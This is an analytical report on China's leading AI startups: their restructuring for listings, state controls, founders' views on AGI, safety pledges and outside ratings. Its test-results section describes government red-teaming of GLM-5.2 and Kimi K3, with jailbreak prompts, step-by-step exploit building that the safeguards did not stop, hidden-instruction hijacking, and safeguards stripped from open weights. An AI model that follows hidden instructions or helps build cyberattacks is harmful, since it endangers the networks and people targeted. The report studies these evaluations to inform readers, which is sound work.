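Moonshot first asked for an exemption, but in May it gave up and emailed shareholders that it would begin dismantling the structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that the officials wanted stronger oversight and simpler compliance after a flurry of listings.

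Under the new arrangement, investors hold their stakes in the mainland company itself, which became a joint-stock company on 29 July, according to registration records. StepFun, another Chinese model developer, had made the same change in April, and observers took that change as preparation for listing a mainland company's shares directly in Hong Kong.

Foreign investors do not have to leave. The plan in May was to set up a joint venture through which dollar funds could keep their investments. By November, a more detailed plan was for Moonshot to buy back early investors' shares in the Cayman company and for them to reinvest the money in the mainland one, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026). The investors might still be able to trade their stakes in dollars through an entity outside the mainland.

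Swapping shares in Moonshot's Cayman company for shares in its mainland company is difficult. If Moonshot buys back an early investor's 5% stake in the Cayman company at one valuation and sells new shares at a higher one, the same money buys less than 5% of the mainland company, and the other shareholders gain. The investor may also owe tax on a very large profit from the buyback, despite having to reinvest it immediately. Investors must then renegotiate the rights attached to their old shares, including how they can eventually sell.

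The terms on which foreign investors could lose out are not public. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* points out that, in May, Moonshot had not said whether it would have to convert its dollar funding rounds into yuan.

Moonshot's dismantling of its Cayman structure was well advanced in mid-November but apparently not complete. People familiar with the process told the South China Morning Post in September that it was unfinished. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was deactivating the Cayman company and transferring investors' stakes, according to a summary by the research firm Sacra. Caixin estimates that a full unwinding takes six to twelve months, followed by regulatory reviews. Counting from May, the unwinding would end between November 2026 and May 2027, so Moonshot has little room for delay if it is to list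 in the first quarter of 2027, as it hopes.

Yang's company asked to keep its structure but had to give it up, which is evidence that private ownership does not put these founders beyond the state's reach. The regulator put similar pressure on other companies, and Yang keeps both the business and a route to a very large listing, so this was not a campaign against Yang.

### Limits on American money, travel and model releases

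Beijing's other reported limits are less well documented. On 24 April Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters account in The Standard, names Moonshot and StepFun among them. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

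The agency denied it in May, when its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had "never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment", as quoted in The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Li added that such investment must obey Chinese law and not harm national security. The denial and Bloomberg's account could both be true, because Bloomberg had described a requirement to get approval for American money, not a ban on all foreign money.

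Three days after the Bloomberg report, the same agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of the company behind the AI agent Manus. Withers calls this the first foreign acquisition that China has publicly blocked on economic security grounds since its current review rules took effect in 2021. Manus had already moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore. A founder who hopes to get rich by selling to an American company now has to assume that Beijing can stop the sale, even if the company has moved abroad.

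*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the government has begun requiring some leading AI professionals at private companies to get approval before going abroad. It cites unnamed people and gives Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples. Officials probably consider Zhipu's chief scientist at least as important as senior staff at those two companies, but this is an inference. There is no confirmed case of officials stopping any of the four companies' founders from travelling.

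Limits on releasing models could matter more commercially. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight models and some not yet released, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Under one option, foreigners could still use the models online but not download the weights, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

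That option would affect the companies unevenly. MiniMax could keep selling its apps abroad. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi for a share of the revenue, and those deals would be at risk if Moonshot could not send the weights overseas. But some foreign developers who now run Chinese models for free might start paying for online access.

China's AI export controls were still only under discussion in the summer of 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no decision and no published regulation. The ideas ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Jamestown Foundation records that Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. At that point the state was either unwilling to stop the release of a leading Chinese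 model or saw an advantage in allowing it.

### What the founders' access has achieved

Yan Junjie has had the most visible access to the leadership. In January 2026, the month MiniMax listed, he spoke at a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government. The premier holds such a meeting each January to hear comments on the draft annual government work report, which sets out economic policy. In May Yan also appeared at a briefing of the State Council Information Office, the government's press office.

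The symposium gave Yan a chance to give the premier his views. The press briefing is weaker evidence of influence, because the government chooses who appears at such events and uses them to present its own message. Still, both invitations fit the idea that the state courts successful founders, since Yan's company earns most of its money abroad and doesn't depend on state orders.

Access may also go to whoever is prominent at the time. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at the premier's symposium in January 2025, just as the company was becoming famous. Official accounts of these meetings usually list the speakers but leave out what each asked for, so it is difficult to trace later policy to Yan's remarks.

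Zhipu's access is less public but may matter more. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Li Qiang. The Commerce Ministry also consulted Zhipu while officials were considering a specific rule that would affect its business. Regulators were still gathering companies' views when TechRepublic reported on the talks.

There is no documented case of Chen, Yan, Yang or any of Zhipu's three founders changing a government policy. Showing that one of them did would require evidence of what the founder wanted, a decision that went that way, and some reason to think officials would otherwise have chosen differently. Evidence that officials consulted a founder is not enough. Private lobbying in China leaves few public traces, so the founders may have had influence that outsiders can't see.

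The best-documented request from any of the four companies is Moonshot's attempt to keep its Cayman structure, which failed. The companies could still influence the rules on foreign access to models. But if Beijing leaves open-weight releases alone, that would not necessarily be because of Zhipu. Officials have their own reasons to want Chinese models used around the world, and Zhipu has not disclosed what it asked for.

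## What the founders say about AGI and safety, and what their companies do

Of the six founders, Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin have said the most about AGI. Both want to build it and have said far less about what could go wrong. Their companies' promises, test results and release decisions are better evidence of how seriously they take the dangers.

### What the founders mean by AGI

In February 2024 Yang told an interviewer that, after 70 or 80 years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law", the pattern by which models improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates the interview, in which Yang divided the route to AGI into layers, with scaling at the base. Above it he put two unsolved problems: representing everything from a novel to a 3D world in one form, and getting a model to keep improving after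 the human data runs out. He compared today's AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and wanted to unplug the data cable. In his account, solving these problems would leave much room for new abilities, so AGI is more an open-ended exploration than a fixed endpoint.

By January 2026 Yang was concentrating on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. At a Beijing summit that Zhipu co-hosted, he argued that models would become better agents by learning more from each token and handling longer inputs. He also touched on risk by quoting a conversation with Kimi. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) summarises his point as being that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. That is a reason to continue, but it doesn't specify which risks Yang takes seriously or what would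 make Moonshot stop.

Yang's 2024 comments on safety research were mostly technical. He thought interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, was about trust, and that nobody would need it if a model hardly ever made things up. He expected alignment, getting a model to do what people intend, to improve with scale too, given the right data. But a model that doesn't make things up can still be dangerous, for example if it writes a working cyberattack on request.

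Tang defines AGI by comparison with the human mind. At the January summit he listed what people have and models lack, including integrated senses, lasting memory, continual learning and self-awareness. By self-awareness he partly meant a model's ability to explain why it produced something. He thought "superintelligence" might come from combining computers' advantages in storage, programming and search, and that AI might one day be conscious.

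In July 2026 Tang wrote to Zhipu's staff about a "Touch High" plan, which puts AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard. The plan has four research priorities:

- Long-horizon tasks: models should move from answering questions to managing large engineering projects.
- Autonomous agent systems: AI "digital employees" should debate, review code and allocate resources among themselves.
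- Full self-training: models should create new knowledge by practising with other models.
- Extreme safety governance: the constraints on models should grow stronger as the models do.

TechNode reports that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the search for the logic behind a model's decisions, as a major direction for the safety work.

Self-training makes that safety work harder. When models generate training data for each other, there is far more to check for things a model shouldn't learn than when people write or choose the data, and there is no human author to ask. Interpretability might partly make up for this by letting researchers examine the model as well as the data, but they can't yet do so reliably for a whole large model. Tang at least put both goals in the same plan, though neither The Standard nor TechNode reports a budget or deadline for the safety work. Zhipu launched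 its second share sale that month, so an ambitious letter also suited its fundraising.

Zhang Peng has been more cautious about timing. In September 2025 he said superintelligence was too vague a concept for a specific timeline. He expected AI in 2030 to surpass people in one or several respects, but Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* quotes him as saying it would be "likely still falling far short in many areas". Zhang and Tang don't necessarily disagree, since Tang's letter sets a direction but no date. Zhang's forecast also doesn't rule out serious danger before AGI, for example from a model that surpasses people only at finding security flaws.

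What Yan Junjie means by AGI is harder to establish. MiniMax's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", is about who gets to use AI and doesn't show whether he thinks AGI is dangerous. Chen Tianshi is known for talking about chips and markets rather than AGI, as one would expect from the head of a chip company, and this doesn't show how he sees the risks.

### What Zhipu promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to decide in advance which dangerous abilities they would not tolerate in a model, and what they would do if a model came close to having them. They also promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

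In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, an effort led by an industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that these and the Seoul commitments both call for red-teaming, openness about what models can and can't do, and internal structures responsible for safety. The Chinese commitments go further on data security and ask for precautions with open-source releases, but unlike the Seoul commitments, they don't focus on red lines and what to do when a model reaches them.

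Singer took the overlap as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were converging. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that conclusion, because "safety" in the Chinese pledge also includes content control. A company could therefore do a lot to fulfil its pledge but little about cyberattacks or loss of control.

Zhipu is the only one of the four companies confirmed to have signed both sets of commitments, so it has made the clearest promise. The central part of that promise was to publish a safety framework, which Zhipu had still not done more than two years after Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

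### How outsiders rate the companies

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Zhipu a D- overall, or 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Zhipu still came fifth of nine developers, ahead of Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first with a C+. Zhipu had received a D, or 1.12, in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

Zhipu got an F for risk assessment, governance and existential safety, the last of which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety. The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was one of five companies to answer the institute's survey. But the reviewers described leaving existential safety to government guidance as "complete passivity".

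Seven experts set these grades, each deciding how to weigh 37 indicators. They worked mainly from public material and survey answers, so a company that does careful work in private can score badly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, its two most recent models at the time of the dispute over open weights. It also added two indicators after the winter edition, so the fall from 1.12 to 0.88 is weak evidence of a real decline. It did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax.

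### What tests of the models found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused during ten tasks that required building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) step by step. Its safeguards seem to depend more on whether a request sounds malicious than on what the resulting code could do.

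GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, and the model was probably more resistant than other open-weight models.

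CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not test any extra filters on Zhipu's online service. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their usual filters switched on. The comparison is fair for users who download GLM-5.2, but it may understate the protection on Zhipu's service. CAISI also scored the biology answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy. Zhipu had reported no safeguard results of its own, which seems inconsistent with its promises of transparency.

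CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

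| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | — | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

K3 was well behind the American models at cyberattacks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot had described K3 at its launch as performing "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. The claim was about general performance, so it could be true of coding and still mislead people about K3's cyber ability.

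K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results don't compare how well each company's public service blocks misuse. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of its success rate.

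Results can also change a great deal with the set-up. Agarwal (2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with step-by-step reasoning on and a content filter active, then ran the official weights through another host with reasoning off and no filter. Some results differed severalfold, but because several settings changed at once, it is hard to tell which mattered most. A single safety score for "Kimi K3" could therefore be badly misleading about the version someone is using.

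There is less evidence about MiniMax, which neither government assessment covered. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, tracks a risk index for models from different developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that MiniMax's risk rose early and then declined, while the highest cyber risk index across all developers rose 31% in a year. The decline is a good sign, but an index can't show whether the company made safety a priority or what it tests before a release.

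Chinese institutions test models too, but often publish less about each one. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released results for 15 models, including four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy rated nine of the 15 medium risk, but it anonymises most of its results. These tests may help regulators, but they give outsiders little evidence for holding founders to their promises.

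### The dispute over releasing Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026. It posted the model's weights, which it can't take back, on 27 July, four days after the British and American testers published their results.

Supporters of open weights emphasise access. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run Chinese models, dismissed concerns about them and argued that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. An American company running K3 on its own machines needn't send data to China. That addresses the privacy concern, but people can also run K3 privately to misuse it.

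Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, a benefit that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* weighs against the risks. Agarwal, for example, tested K3 without Moonshot's filter. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

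Moonshot also had a commercial reason to release the weights. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, companies with more chips could serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

Critics object that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and CAISI warns that people who host a model themselves can strip out its tendency to refuse. So better safeguards in K3 would have helped against casual misuse, but not against a determined attacker who can remove them. The decision to release the weights therefore matters more than the quality of the refusals. The closed American models are better at cyberattacks, but their developers can suspend accounts and update filters when they discover misuse.

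The harm K3's release could do depends on how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have. A model that once completed an attack on a weakly defended network might help an inexperienced attacker more than an expert. The objection becomes stronger as open models improve, because the developer has to judge the danger before release and can't recall the model afterwards. In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense". If Moonshot has tightened its safeguards, that improves its own service and future models, but it can't change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

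Zhipu was more cautious with its next release. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

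It then released them under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open models with strong cyber skills, although OpenAI competes with Zhipu for customers.

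The delay is the best evidence that Zhipu will let a safety concern affect a product, but it was short. Moonshot had taken 11 days to release K3's weights without calling the gap a safety measure. Zhipu had published no framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which test result, if any, would have made it keep GLM-5.3 closed.

### Whether the founders' silence means low concern

The founders may say little about danger because it doesn't worry them much. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gives this view some support in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, where he describes China's AI community as less focused than America's on AGI timelines and an "intelligence explosion", and more concerned with practical applications. This fits Tang poorly, since he wants models to train themselves, but it could fit others at the four companies.

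The founders may also prefer to raise concerns through their companies and the state. China launched a network of institutions in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the country has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. A founder who needs regulators' approval for a share listing has good reason to speak to officials privately. Warning the public that the company's main product could be catastrophic might also put off investors.

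Zhipu's conduct fits this explanation fairly well. It signed both sets of commitments, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and delayed GLM-5.3, and Tang made safety one of his four priorities. But deference to the state doesn't explain why Zhipu hasn't published a safety framework. The subject isn't taboo, since Chinese authorities have issued a national AI safety governance framework, now in its third version.

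Low concern fits Moonshot better, at least until October. Yang warned against letting fear stop progress, and Moonshot released K3's weights after two governments had reported that the model's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work. Moonshot may have judged K3 too weak to be very dangerous, and the governments' test results partly support that judgement. If Moonshot explained its reasoning publicly, readers could tell whether it had weighed the risk or was indifferent to it.

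Yan's and Chen's silence about safety is weak evidence of whether they care about it. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements about safety that didn't match their companies' conduct, so speaking about safety doesn't guarantee that a leader cares about it. MiniMax could give better evidence of Yan's priorities by publishing what it tests for and what would stop a release. Cambricon doesn't decide whether its customers' models are safe to release, so Chen's views would show, if anywhere, in whom the company sells to and on what terms.
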